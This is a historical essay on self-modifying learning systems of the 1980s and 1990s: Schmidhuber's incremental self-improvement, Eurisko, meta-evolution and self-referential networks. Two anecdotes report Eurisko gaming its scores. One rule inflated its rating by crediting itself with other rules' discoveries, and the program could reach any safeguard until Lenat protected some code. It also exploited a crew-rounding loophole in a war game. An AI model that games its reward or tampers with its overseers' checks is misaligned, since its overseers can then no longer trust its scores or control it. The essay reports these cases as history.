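# Self-modifying learning systems: the incremental self-improvement work of the 1990s and its place in AI history

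## Learning, bias and what it means to change a learning method

Incremental self-improvement is an approach to machine learning in which a program can change how it learns. Most learning programs update what they have learned using a procedure that a programmer writes once and that then stays fixed. In incremental self-improvement, the procedure is part of what the program has learned, so it can change too. The program acts, collects a numerical reward, and occasionally runs instructions that change how likely it is to take various actions later, including making further changes. A fixed rule that the program cannot change, the success-story algorithm, undoes these changes unless the program collects reward faster after making them. The idea is related to recursive self-improvement, a phrase most people know from forecasts about runaway AI.

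Jürgen Schmidhuber (1994) proposed the approach at the Technical University of Munich in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, a report he published that November and revised the following January. The work then moved to IDSIA, an AI research institute in Lugano, Switzerland, where Jieyu Zhao and Marco Wiering joined it and a Swiss research grant titled "incremental self-improvement" supported it. Schmidhuber (2017) lists the 1994 report among his own papers, after a 1987 diploma thesis and a 1993 neural-network paper, and before a 1996 report with Zhao and Wiering and a book chapter with Zhao and Nicol Schraudolph. The series ends around 1998.

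Schmidhuber asked whether anyone could build a learner that adapts its own way of learning to any environment it meets, limited only by the size of its hardware, even when nobody knows beforehand what patterns the environment contains. He answered that it was possible in principle. How much that qualification limits his claim depends on a few general ideas about learning.

### A learner in a maze

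In their 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore describe reinforcement learning as the problem of an agent that has to learn by trial and error. On each step the agent gets input from its environment, chooses an action, and receives a number, the reward, that measures its success. Nobody tells it which action would have been best. It aims to collect as much reward as it can over the long run.

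One example is a small maze that Schmidhuber borrowed from the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton. It is a 9-by-6 grid with obstacles on seven squares. The agent can step north, south, east or west. Whenever it reaches the goal, it earns a reward of 100 and goes back to the start. The shortest route takes 14 moves, but an agent that has not yet learned anything usually takes many more to reach the goal for the first time.

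The policy is the modifiable part of the agent that determines its actions. In the simplest case, it is a table with one row for each field. The learning algorithm changes the policy in response to reward. Its hardest task is credit assignment, which means determining which of the many earlier steps contributed to a reward that arrives only at the goal.

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, was the most popular algorithm for this job at the time of the survey. It keeps a table of estimates. For every state $s$ (here, a field of the maze) and every action $a$, the entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates how much reward the agent will collect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible, with later reward counting for somewhat less. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ that brings reward $r$, the agent corrects one entry:

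$$Q(s,a) := Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\bigr)$$

The large bracket holds the difference between the step's new estimated value and the table's previous estimate. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of that difference is added to the entry, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, discounts later reward. Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and every entry in the table starts at zero. The first time the agent steps onto the goal, the entry for that last step rises from 0 to 50. The next time it takes the step before that one, it gets no reward, but the field it reaches now has an entry of 50, so the entry for the earlier step rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 50 = 22.5. Over many trips, value spreads back from the goal towards the start, until the agent can find its way by picking the largest entry in each row.

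### What can change in a learner

When experience changes the entries in the table, the agent behaves differently. It used to go south from its starting position, and now it goes north. This is ordinary learning, and the formula stays the same.

A programmer could also add a second procedure that monitors progress and lowers $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.1 when the estimates fluctuate too much. This tunes a parameter, so the agent learns at a different pace but still by the same formula, and the added procedure is also fixed. Schmidhuber knew of plenty of similar work, such as genetic algorithms (programs that search by random variation and selection) that adjust the learning rates of neural networks, but he refused to call it self-referential. In his view, the extra level typically defers the credit-assignment problem, since some procedure must now determine which adjustments of the learning rate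 deserve credit.

Changing the method means replacing the formula. The agent might begin to keep a list of its last twenty moves and, on reaching the goal, raise the table entries for all of them at once. Or it might drop the table and assemble a routine for following walls. Adjusting $\alpha$ cannot produce either change. To make such a change by itself, an agent needs a learning procedure that its own actions can alter, written in a language rich enough to express other procedures. Schmidhuber's design does not separate the levels, so the program that decides where the agent walks also contains the instructions that change the program.

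Meta-learning, or learning to learn, means improving a learning method through experience. The term can be used loosely. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997), the main journal account of the work, reserves it for learners that compare learning methods, measure how early learning affects later learning, and use those measurements to keep some methods and discard others. This excludes a learner that improves by luck. The definition requires learners to select methods on evidence, however much or little of themselves they can change. A program that scrambles its own code at random therefore doesn't meet it, even if it can change all of that code, while a procedure that tries ten values of $\alpha$ and keeps the one after which later learning went fastest arguably does, though it changes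 very little.

### When the input does not identify the state

Sometimes a better learning rate does not help, and only a different method will work. Q-learning's estimates are proven to converge to the correct values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and $\alpha$ shrinks at a suitable rate. The proof also assumes a Markovian environment, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action. To use this property, the agent must be able to identify which state it is in from its current input.

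Kaelbling and colleagues give a toy example of a partially observable environment, in which the current input does not tell the learner which state it is in. An agent leaves an office to find the printer and ends up in one of two stretches of hall that look the same. It should step east in one and west in the other. Q-learning has a single row for both places, and the right entry for one is wrong for the other. An agent that always does the same thing in "hall" needs, on average, an infinite number of steps to reach the printer. Choosing at random is better, and the best probabilities are about 0.6 for east and 0.4 for west. To behave really well, the agent needs to remember what it did and saw before it got there, and adjusting $\alpha$ cannot provide that memory.

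Sutton's maze agent received its position as input. Schmidhuber's version instead senses whether each of the four neighbouring fields is blocked and whether it is on the goal, along with a few readings of its own internal workings, such as a clock. The four neighbour readings can form at most 16 patterns, and the maze has 47 open fields, so many fields look alike.

A test on a far larger maze, with 952 open fields, shows how much this matters in practice. When every field had a distinct input, Q-learning solved the maze after an average of 694,933 steps over ten runs. Schmidhuber and colleagues then gave one version of the algorithm only the state of the four surrounding fields, and another a record of its five most recent instructions. Neither solved the maze within a billion steps in any of five runs. These were fairly bare versions of Q-learning, and the team had tuned their settings only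 coarsely on smaller mazes. Other researchers had already begun to add memory to Q-learning, for instance by using a window of recent observations or neural networks that learn what to remember. The failure is therefore good evidence against the plain algorithm, but rather weak evidence against the other methods available in 1997.

Schmidhuber's group in Lugano also objected that standard methods ignored the reward a learner misses while it is learning. Proofs of convergence concern an infinite run, but the group's learner has a single life of limited length and could use the time it spends learning to collect reward. Kaelbling and colleagues, who were not involved in the Lugano design, likewise called guarantees of eventual perfection "reassuring, but useless in practical terms". The Lugano group counted time spent learning in its measure of success, but admitted that it could not guarantee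 how fast its learner would improve, because that depends on the environment and on the instructions the learner starts with.

### Inductive bias and the limits of general learning

A learner that has seen part of a problem has to guess about the rest. Inductive bias is whatever makes it try some solutions before others or prefer them. In a maze, much of the bias lies in which actions the agent is given. An agent that can only take single steps must discover corridors one square at a time, while an agent with the instruction "walk forward until something blocks the way, then turn left" can travel the length of a corridor in one action. Schmidhuber warned that a task that takes minutes with one set of instructions might take a day of computing with another. In the papers from Lugano, every change to the policy counts as a shift of inductive bias because it changes what the learner will try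 next, and a shift is good if it makes reward come faster in the long run.

The 1994 report opens with an argument that no bias can suit every problem. The argument rests on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs a given string of symbols. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has very low complexity because a one-line program can print it, while a list of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the list itself. Most strings are like the coin tosses, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. For a string of $n$ bits picked at random, the chance that a program at least $k$ bits shorter than the string can produce it is at most $2^{1-k}$. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) restate this bound in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. For $k =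 20$, it is about two in a million.

Now suppose the task is to learn a relation between strings. The learner sees some inputs with their outputs, the training set, and has to predict the outputs for others, the test set. If the relation is picked at random from all possible relations, the shortest program that computes the test set is almost certainly about as long as the test set. Access to the training set does not make a shorter program possible, because the two sets have no pattern in common. The training set therefore gives no information about the test set, and no learner can do better than guess. David Wolpert proved related results, the no-free-lunch theorems, in the same decade. According to one of them, every learner gets 50% of unseen cases right when averaged over all possible yes-or-no classification problems.

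This is mathematically sound, but the problems people meet are not drawn evenly from all possible problems. Schmidhuber pointed out that the problems people consider typical are wildly untypical of the set of all problems. He conjectured that this is because the real world may itself run on a short algorithm. There is now decent evidence for the more modest claim that real problems are full of regularities and that very different problems share some of them. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of most of the real datasets they tried to well below the size that random labels would need. They also rearranged tables of data on advertising clicks and airline delays into the shape of pictures and fed them to networks designed to recognise images. The networks were still biased towards the correct labels over random ones, although the tables have no spatial structure.

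The condition applies twice to a learner that changes its own method. Learning within a task requires a pattern in that task, and learning how to learn also requires a pattern across tasks, so that a method that worked earlier works again. Schmidhuber and colleagues add that even a shared pattern does not guarantee success, because Kolmogorov complexity does not account for time. A short program may lead from the old solution to the new one but take far too long to find. It is also always possible to construct what the 1994 report calls "cruel" environments, where experience is useless and neither incremental self-improvement nor any other way of learning helps. An example would be a maze in which new coin tosses decide at every step where each move leads.

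So a learner needs a bias that fits its world, and someone or something has to supply it. Kaelbling and colleagues looked at working applications, including a juggling robot and a food-packing line, and found that each needed extra knowledge from its programmers. They concluded that researchers would have to give up learning from a blank slate on complex problems. Most of their remedies rely on a human teacher or programmer to present easy problems before hard ones, divide a big task into small ones, or build in reflexes that keep a robot out of trouble while it learns.

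Schmidhuber accepted that programmers should build in what they know, but he wanted the learner to acquire the rest of its bias itself. He acknowledged that such a learner has to search for learning strategies as well as solutions, so an ordinary algorithm with the right bias built in will solve many toy tasks sooner. He hoped that over a long life in a regular environment the acquired bias would make up for the slow start. The later evidence on shared regularity supports his assumption that the environment is regular, but it also weakens the case for building such a learner. If one fixed training method that favours simple patterns already does well on images, text and airline delays, a learner has less to gain from rewriting its method than it seemed to have in 1994.

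## Earlier designs: Eurisko, evolving evolution, and networks that change their own weights

Programs that modified their own methods existed before 1994, and Schmidhuber had designed some of them. They differed in how much of itself each program could change and in what determined whether a change was kept. The 1994 report criticizes all of them on one or both of these points.

### Eurisko

In the mid-1970s Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics. It started with some concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to examine, combine or vary next. Under one heuristic, when some but not all examples of one concept were also examples of another, AM made the overlap a new concept. Haase (1987) explains in *Discovery Systems* how AM used this rule to reach the prime numbers. Some factorisations consist of just two numbers, so AM defined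 the set of such factorisations and then looked at which numbers had them.

AM eventually stopped making progress. It kept producing new concepts, but it had only the heuristics Lenat had given it, and these did not suit the fields it was moving into. His apparently simple remedy was to have the program explore heuristics as one more subject. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes the results after six years of work.

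Eurisko stores everything it works with, from prime numbers to laser guns, as a record with named slots. A heuristic is also a record, with slots for when it applies and what it does. One heuristic can operate on another just as it operates on a number, so Lenat saw no need for a separate class of rules about rules. The program picks a topic, then a task within it, then the heuristics relevant to that task. It runs them and records how long they took and what they produced.

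A rule that Lenat labels H12 had run successfully many times, and another rule called for generalising any operation with such a record. Eurisko therefore generalised H12 by replacing an AND with an OR in the quick check that came before its full test of relevance. The altered rule passed the quick check much more often but was relevant no more often than the original. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new rules, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace AND with OR in the conditions of a heuristic, and another was never to generalise the quick check at all. Most of these rules were bound to be too sweeping, so the program followed each only some of the time and recorded the results. The first became permanent, as did a variant of the second. This comes close to the strict meaning of meta-learning in the 1997 paper, because the program chose between ways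 of searching based on how well they had worked.

Eurisko scored its records from 0 to 1000, and Lenat called these scores Worth. A record could have two scores, one for the record itself and one for the thing it described. The first reflected, among other things, how little processor time the record had wasted and how many changes to it had been useful. The energy gun, a weapon in a war game, lost 100 points as a record because Eurisko spent time looking for analogies between it and other weapons and found little of use. Its score as a weapon fell from 500 to 100 because dozens of simulated battles showed that ships could carry enough armour to make it harmless. Other things being equal, Eurisko ran rules with higher scores first.

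The war game also brought Eurisko its best-known success. In the Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron tournament, each player designs a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat typed in 146 records about the game and a starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko then altered fleets and simulated battles between them. After a battle it compared the two sides, wrote several general rules that would each have favoured the winner, and checked them against earlier battles. If more than one rule passed, it designed fleets that each followed one of those rules and broke the others, then simulated battles between them.

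Eurisko's fleet of 96 mostly small, slow, heavily armoured ships won the United States national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and a new Eurisko fleet won again in 1982. One heuristic from the first year recommended designs that were nearly, but not quite, extreme. In the second year it quickly led to a ship with almost no defences that mattered in the final. Experience with one task sped up work on the next, although the two tasks were very similar.

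It is hard to say how much of the win was Eurisko's doing. The program used 1,300 hours of processor time on the fleets. After every twelve hours or so, Lenat read the printouts, deleted heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. For the fleets, at least, he was therefore partly judging the changes himself. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko about 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. This is his own estimate, and he gives no comparison with an unattended run. He does write that Eurisko would have corrected the flawed design rules eventually, but only after wasting "inordinate amounts of time".

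Haase, who reimplemented much of Lenat's work for his own discovery program, Cyrano, found a subtler kind of human help in AM. AM had constructed lists in which every element was the same symbol, so the lists differed only in length. Lenat named these lists "Numbers", and in Haase's view the name connected them to the idea of quantity, which AM itself did not represent.

Lenat also stored Eurisko's control loop as records so that the program could rewrite it. He reports that these rewrites "always resulted in bugs". Changes to ordinary program code went only slightly better. Eurisko is written in Lisp, which has a fast test for whether two things are the same object and a slower one for whether they have the same contents. Eurisko found that anything passing the fast test also passes the slow one, and began to swap one test for the other in its own code. Most of the swaps were useless or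 broke something, though a few were improvements. Lenat compared large programs to structures in unstable equilibrium, where a random change is far more likely to cause an error than to produce something new and useful.

One of the first rules that Eurisko wrote soon reached a Worth score of 999, and for some time Lenat could not see why. Whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. The rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add, so he finally set aside a small layer of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

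### Why Eurisko worked when it did

Lenat found heuristics much harder to discover than mathematical concepts, though he had expected them to be about as easy. He came to think that mathematics had been a lucky choice of subject for AM. In AM, the definition of a concept was a short piece of Lisp. The definition of a set of sets, for example, checks that something is a set and that each of its elements is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout gives a definition of lists of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Small edits to short Lisp expressions often give meaningful mathematics because the language and the subject are closely related.

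Heuristics have no such relationship with Lisp. At first each heuristic had two working parts, a condition and an action, and many of these parts ran to more than a page of code. Editing them almost always produced useless results. Over several years Lenat split the two parts into dozens of narrow slots, each with a predictable kind of content, such as a slot for whatever a rule prints when it finishes. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the same simple edits began to yield useful rules. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown concluded more generally that representation plays a crucial role, and asked where the meaning of a program's discoveries resides.

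This weakens the case for Eurisko as a program that improved itself, because much of the improvement came from Lenat's redesign of the language in which it stored its rules. But Eurisko also added some slots itself, about one for every seven heuristics it found. In one stretch of about 500 hours on mathematics, it considered around a thousand new concepts, 200 of which proved interesting. These included eleven valuable new heuristics and seven useful new kinds of slot, but none of the heuristics was a powerful one specific to set theory or number theory.

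Haase added that any program meant to keep improving must produce results it can use as material for the next round. The AM rule that led to numbers did not meet this requirement, and AM used it only once. The rule could recognise only a few kinds of regularity in lists, all of which Lenat had built in, and it could do nothing further with the lists of identical symbols it produced.

### Evolving the programs that do the evolving

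Schmidhuber took up the problem as a student in Munich. His diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), names Eurisko and Cyrano among its sources of ideas. It starts from the claim that no small set of fixed algorithms can capture what learning is. It argues that a system should instead treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies for solving it.

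The thesis followed a student project in which Schmidhuber and two colleagues, Dickmanns and Winklhofer, used a genetic algorithm to evolve programs for simple tasks. The algorithm makes new programs from a pool of existing ones by mutation, which changes a piece at random, and by crossover, which combines pieces of two programs. Neither operation takes account of what the pieces do, and Schmidhuber wanted the computer to find better operations.

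His scheme, meta-evolution, adds a second pool of programs that produce altered versions of programs in the first pool. They are rewarded according to how well the altered versions perform. One might, for example, evolve to leave working loops intact and change only the numbers inside them. A third pool holds programs that alter those in the second, and the hierarchy can continue without end.

Lenat had already met the practical difficulty with this approach in Eurisko, where testing a rule took about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, since the rule might have to produce a dozen concepts before its value became clear. If every level needed a dozen trials on the level below, then judging a single program three levels above the task would take 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 trials of ordinary programs. Also, on a finite computer some pool has to be the highest, and that pool still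 changes by blind mutation and crossover.

In the 1994 report Schmidhuber recalls that separate levels had come to seem "unnatural" to him, so the thesis also proposes a system without them, called PSALMs (prototypical self-referential associating learning mechanisms). The system applies its initial strategies to themselves to develop more complicated ones. To do this, it must be able to inspect and change all of its relevant parts, and its environment must exert some pressure in favour of changes that make sense there. The thesis's bibliographic record lists the "bucket brigade" among its keywords. This is John Holland's method of credit assignment, in which each rule that acts passes part of the credit it receives to the rules that made its action possible, so reward moves backwards one step at a time.

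Schmidhuber built a simple language that could refer to itself and extend itself, and put it under evolutionary pressure. According to the thesis abstract, the results were "not suited to show concrete cases of self-reference", and the machines available were clearly too weak to make meaningful self-reference likely within a reasonable time. He presented the thesis as a source of inspiration rather than a practical guide.

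By 1994 he also blamed the thesis's lack of a convincing way to assign credit across the whole system. Faster machines would have let a PSALM try more changes, but would not have helped it determine which ones to keep. *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (Schmidhuber, 2020) describes PSALMs as a first kind of meta-reinforcement learning. That may be a fair description of the design, but by his own account in 1987, the experiments did not show it working.

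### A network that reads and changes its own weights

Schmidhuber's next attempt used neural networks. A neural network turns inputs into outputs through connected units, and each connection has a weight, a number that determines how strongly one unit influences another. Schmidhuber thought of the weights as the network's program. In 1991 he published a design in which one network learns to set the weights of another. In papers from 1992 and 1993 he combined the two into a single network that learns to set its own weights, and called its set of weights a self-referential weight matrix.

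At each time step this network receives its ordinary inputs, along with a signal that gives its recent error or reward. Some of its outputs deal with the task. Others spell out the address of a weight to read, the address of a weight to change, and the size of the change. The value of the weight it reads arrives as another input at the next step. In simplified form, if the outputs at time $t$ address weight $k$ and specify a change $\Delta(t)$, then

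$$w_k(t+1) = w_k(t) + \Delta(t)$$

The network needs few outputs to address its weights, because the length of an address grows only with the logarithm of the number of weights. A network with 10,000 weights can address any one of them with 14 binary digits, since $2^{14}$ is 16,384.

With suitable starting weights, such a network could carry out a learning procedure as part of its normal activity. It might register a large error, read a weight that contributed to it, and lower that weight. Later in the same run, it might change the weights that controlled this adjustment, and so adjust weights differently from then on. Schmidhuber notes that a network cannot learn a better way of using its errors or rewards if it cannot see them.

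The design uses gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, to find suitable starting weights. Gradient descent calculates how a slight change in each starting weight would affect the error over a training episode, then adjusts all the starting weights slightly to reduce that error. This works because the outputs depend smoothly on the weights, even when the network has changed some of them during the episode. The network therefore learns within each episode, by altering its weights with whatever procedure it has acquired, and more slowly over many episodes, as gradient descent improves the starting weights.

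Schmidhuber claims that the network can "in principle" run any computable procedure for changing its weights. To do so it needs the right starting weights, which gradient descent may never find. In the 1994 report he names local minima as a problem, meaning settings from which every small change makes things worse, although much better settings exist further away. He also objects that the training needs repeatable sequences, which a learner with a single life does not have. He concludes that, in general, such training cannot take the entire history of learning into account.

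### Solomonoff's incremental search

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff published a mathematical theory of inductive inference that treats data as more probable when short programs can produce them. It became the basis of algorithmic probability. In 1990 he proposed a system that solves a series of problems and uses its earlier solutions to find later ones faster. The 1994 report lists this system among the attempts to extend Levin search, which gives each candidate program running time in proportion to its probability. Solomonoff's extension assigns probabilities to subprograms that have already succeeded.

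For example, suppose a language has 20 equally likely instructions, and the solution to a new problem is a particular sequence of six. A random choice of six instructions produces it once in $20^6$, or 64 million, attempts. Suppose also that three consecutive instructions in that sequence were part of an earlier solution, and the system has added them to the language as a single twenty-first instruction. The solution is then four instructions long, and a random choice of four produces it about once in $21^4$, or 194,000, attempts. This makes it about 330 times more likely, and Levin search would find it sooner by roughly the same factor. If the fragment doesn't help with the new problem, the extra instruction slows the search slightly.

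The search procedure stays the same while its bias changes with experience. Solomonoff also mentioned that self-improvement can be stated as an optimisation problem with a time limit and given to the same kind of search, which then looks for better ways to assign probabilities to programs. Schmidhuber objected that this only moves credit assignment up a level and does not necessarily make the best use of computing time or past experience. He reported that Solomonoff was well aware of the difficulty and called self-improvement a "more distant goal", which would first require training the system on more mathematics and on optimisation problems.

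Schmidhuber had tried something similar. In September 1994 he ran Levin search and, after each success, slightly raised the probabilities of the instructions that the successful program had used. He admits that some of the results looked more impressive at first glance than his later results with incremental self-improvement, but adds that this comparison ignores the bias built into the earlier system. He had no principled way to decide how to adjust the probabilities, and his dissatisfaction with this led him to incremental self-improvement.

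### How well the criticism holds up

Schmidhuber writes in a footnote that Eurisko, like every other earlier approach he knew of, was "quite limited", either because many essential aspects of its behaviour could not be modified, because it lacked a convincing global strategy for assigning credit, or both. For Eurisko he cites a companion paper, Lenat's *Theory formation by heuristic search* (1983), which refers readers to the next paper in the series for the program's design.

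That next paper gives little support to the first half of the complaint. Eurisko's rules could reach nearly all of its code, and Lenat had to take some of that access away. The main limit was that most changes to the code broke it. Schmidhuber has a much stronger case on credit assignment. Lenat's scores mixed processor time, fruitful analogies, simulated victories and his own preferences, and a rule could reach 999 out of 1000 by adding its name to other rules' work. Eurisko kept records of how individual rules performed, but Lenat describes no general test of whether a change improved the program in the long run.

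The criticism is weaker when applied to the self-referential network. Gradient descent assigns credit across a whole training episode, including credit for an early weight change that makes a later one useful. It does this for each starting weight separately, which is finer-grained than deciding whether to keep or undo a whole batch of changes. This is a good global method for a task that a programmer can repeat thousands of times. It falls short if the learner has a single life and must count all the time it has spent learning, a condition Schmidhuber chose to impose. The criticism of Solomonoff mostly restates what he had said himself, since he deliberately kept the search method fixed and put off self-improvement until later.

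Schmidhuber, like Lenat, arrived at a protected layer of code, which in his 1994 design is the fixed rule that judges changes. This layer judges changes by reward from the environment, so a rule that merely adds its name to a list of discoverers would gain nothing. A learner can still earn reward in ways that nobody intended. In the fleet game, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board. The first hit reduced the crew to 100, and the ship fought on unimpaired.

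## A program that rewrites its own instruction probabilities

The learner in the 1994 report consists of an array of numbered storage cells, a table of probabilities that serves as its policy, and a fixed rule for judging changes to the table. It puts together its own program as it runs by drawing instructions at random. The table determines how likely it is to draw each instruction, and a few of the instructions change the table.

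### How the learner draws an instruction

Schmidhuber divides the storage into work cells, which hold data, and program cells, which hold instructions. Every cell contains a whole number. In his experiments, the addresses run from −1000 to 100, and the contents range from −10,000 to 10,000. The environment writes the agent's inputs into some of the work cells. A separate variable, the instruction pointer, holds the address of the next program cell.

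Each program cell has its own row of probabilities, with one entry for every number the learner may write into that cell. In one experiment the learner had 19 instructions, numbered from 0 to 18, so each row had 19 entries. Each entry started at 1/19, or about 0.053, so a new learner was equally likely to choose any instruction for any cell.

Suppose the pointer is at cell 30, and the instruction Add has the number 4. The learner draws a number from row 30 and writes it into cell 30. If the number is 4, the learner also draws three arguments from rows 31, 32 and 33 and writes them into the corresponding cells, because Add takes two numbers and a place to put their sum. A syntax check then rejects instructions that break the rules, for example by writing outside the work cells. If the instruction passes, the learner executes it, and the pointer moves on to cell 34. If it fails, the current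 run ends and the pointer goes back to the first program cell. This cycle repeats for as long as the learner exists.

In this example, a 4 in cell 31 would be an argument. But if a jump later takes the pointer straight to cell 31, a 4 there means Add. Both draws use row 31, so a change that makes a useful argument more likely also makes the instruction with the same number more likely.

An argument can take only 19 values, too few to address each of the about 1,100 storage cells directly. Schmidhuber therefore lets most arguments refer to a register, one of a few work cells that hold the addresses of other cells. If registers 2, 3 and 4 contain −40, −41 and −42, and cells −40 and −41 contain 7 and 5, then Add(2, 3, 4) writes 12 into cell −42. Once the learner has changed the addresses in the registers, the same instruction acts on different cells.

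The learner draws a new instruction each time the pointer reaches a cell, so a loop may do something different on every pass. In an earlier system, Schmidhuber kept each drawn instruction until the end of the run. Keeping instructions favours programs that repeat a few of them many times, but some of these programs never halt, so the system also needs a time limit.

### What the instructions do

Seventeen instructions are the same for every task in the 1994 report. The programmer adds a few more for the task at hand.

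| Kind | Instructions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Add, Sub, Mul, Div, Rem, Inc, Dec | Calculate with the contents of work cells |
| Copying | Mov, Init | Copy a number, or put a small number into a cell |
| Control | Jmp, Jmpleq, Jmpeq, Stop | Move the pointer, in two cases only after comparing two numbers, or end the run |
| Input and output | Read and Write, or four one-step moves | Sense or change the environment |
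| Self-referential | GetP, IncP, DecP, EndSelfMod | Read, raise or lower a probability, or end a batch of changes so that the fixed rule can judge it |

The task of filling 30 variables with the right numbers adds two instructions, Read and Write, for a total of 19. The maze task instead adds four move instructions, for a total of 21, and each instruction's probability starts at 1/21.

Schmidhuber describes this language as universal, meaning that its instructions can in principle be combined into a program for any computation that fits into the available storage. Jumps that depend on a comparison are important for this because they let the learner do one thing when a number is high and another when it is low.

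### Raising and lowering a probability

IncP needs the address of a program cell, the value whose probability it should raise, and the size of the change. It takes the size from a work cell, which must contain a number from 1 to 99. Dividing that number by 100 gives a fraction $f$. If the chosen value has probability $p$, and $q$ stands for any other entry in the row, then IncP makes these changes:

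$$p := 1 - f(1-p), \qquad q := f q$$

IncP shrinks $1 - p$, the probability of drawing any value other than the chosen one. If the work cell contains 50, $f$ is 0.5 and this probability halves. It is initially 18/19, so it falls to 9/19, which leaves 10/19 for the chosen value. A single instruction therefore raises the chosen value's probability from 0.053 to 0.526 and lowers that of each of the other 18 values from 0.053 to 0.026.

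DecP multiplies $p$ by $f$ and distributes the freed probability among the other entries in proportion to their size. With $f = 0.5$ and 19 equal entries of 0.053, the chosen entry falls to 0.026 and the other 18 each rise to 0.054.

GetP multiplies a probability by 10,000, rounds it to a whole number and stores the result in a work cell. An untouched entry of 1/19 becomes 526. The learner can then calculate with this number or compare it with another. Schmidhuber included GetP for introspection, but later versions rarely did. *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* (2019), a study that rebuilt the learner and tested it on new mazes, leaves GetP out for this reason. It follows the description in *A General Method for Incremental Self-Improvement and Multi-agent Learning in Unrestricted Environments* (Schmidhuber, 1999), a book chapter based on the 1994 report.

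Schmidhuber and colleagues simplified the machine for one of their 1997 experiments. It had 50 program cells and seven instructions: Add, Sub, Mul, Mov, a jump back to the first cell, EndSelfMod, and IncProb, which replaces IncP and DecP. IncProb always raises an entry by 15 percent and then renormalises the row, dividing every entry by the new total so that the row again adds up to 1. In an untouched row, each entry is 1/7, or 0.143. Raising one entry by 15 percent brings it to 0.164 and the row's total to 1.021, and renormalising then reduces the entry to 0.161.

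Each raise is much smaller than the change a single IncP can make. Starting from 1/7, an entry needs 13 such raises to pass one half and 29 to pass 0.9, provided nothing else in the row changes. The 1997 learner also cannot directly lower an entry and has to raise others in the same row.

### Learning and meta-learning in the same row

The 1997 version is easier to follow by hand because its arguments are plain numbers. To find the address of a program cell, the learner multiplies IncProb's first argument by 7 and adds the second. The third argument is the value whose probability IncProb raises in that cell. IncProb is instruction 5, and Mul, which multiplies, is instruction 2. Every instruction takes up four cells.

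Consider a new learner that happens to draw the following twelve numbers:

| Cells | Numbers drawn | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 5, 0, 4, 5 | IncProb(0, 4, 5) | Raises the probability of IncProb in cell 4 from 0.143 to 0.161 |
| 4–7 | 5, 1, 1, 2 | IncProb(1, 1, 2) | Raises the probability of Mul in cell 8 from 0.143 to 0.161 |
| 8–11 | 2, 0, 0, 6 | Mul(0, 0, 6) | Squares the number in work cell 0 and writes the result into work cell 6 |

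In this experiment, the environment reads the learner's answer from work cell 6, so the third instruction is an attempt at the task. The second makes a similar attempt more likely in future, which is ordinary learning. The first makes the learner more likely to change its own probabilities when the pointer next reaches cell 4. This changes how it learns, but the learner made both changes with the same instruction and in the same table. If it had drawn 0, 4, 5 again as the arguments in cells 5 to 7, the IncProb in cell 4 would have raised its own probability a second time, from 0.161 to 0.181.

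The learner can also change which modifications it is likely to make later. At the start, it draws the instruction IncProb(1, 1, 2) in cells 4 to 7 once in 2,401 visits on average, since each of the four numbers has a probability of 1/7. Raising each number's probability thirteen times would bring this to about once in 15 visits. The learner would then make Mul more likely in cell 8 much more often, as a result of its own earlier instructions.

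In *Reinforcement learning with self-modifying policies* (1997), Schmidhuber, Zhao and Schraudolph call a policy self-modifying if it contains modifiable parts of the algorithm that changes it. Meta-learning in the strict sense also requires evidence about which changes to keep, which the fixed rule provides here.

The table can express only as much of a learning method as the other instructions allow, and the seven instructions of the 1997 experiment allow rather little. Add, Sub, Mul and Mov affect only work cells, whose contents cannot influence which number the learner draws next or which probability IncProb raises. The learner can make certain changes more frequent, but it cannot make a change depend on what it has just observed or calculated, and only the fixed rule connects its changes to reward.

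The 1994 language is much richer. In the task with 30 variables, the environment writes the latest reward into a work cell. A program could save that number, compare it with the next one, and jump to an IncP instruction only if the reward had gone up. This would be a simple learning rule like those programmers normally write themselves.

But a new learner is very unlikely to draw such a rule by chance. A comparison, an IncP and a Mov to save the latest reward occupy 11 cells, so a particular version of the rule comes up about once in $10^{14}$ attempts, even if the registers already hold the right addresses. Many other versions would work equally well, but the learners in these experiments ran for only about a billion time steps. A rule like this would have to develop through smaller changes that brought in reward before the rule was complete.

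### Why no probability reaches zero

Schmidhuber set a minimum probability for each entry, 0.001 in the experiments. If an entry reached zero, the learner could never draw that value in that cell again, even if it later needed that instruction. IncP and DecP have no effect if they would make any entry in the row smaller than this minimum. The 1997 version has the same minimum.

Because of this floor, every possible program always keeps some chance of running, though the odds change. The floor also ensures that the learner will eventually draw Stop and EndSelfMod, so no run or batch of changes can go on forever.

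A nonzero probability may still be far too small to matter. If all four numbers of an instruction have the minimum probability, the learner draws that instruction once in $10^{12}$ visits on average, a thousand times the length of its life. In practice, it could only recover the instruction by first raising those probabilities again.

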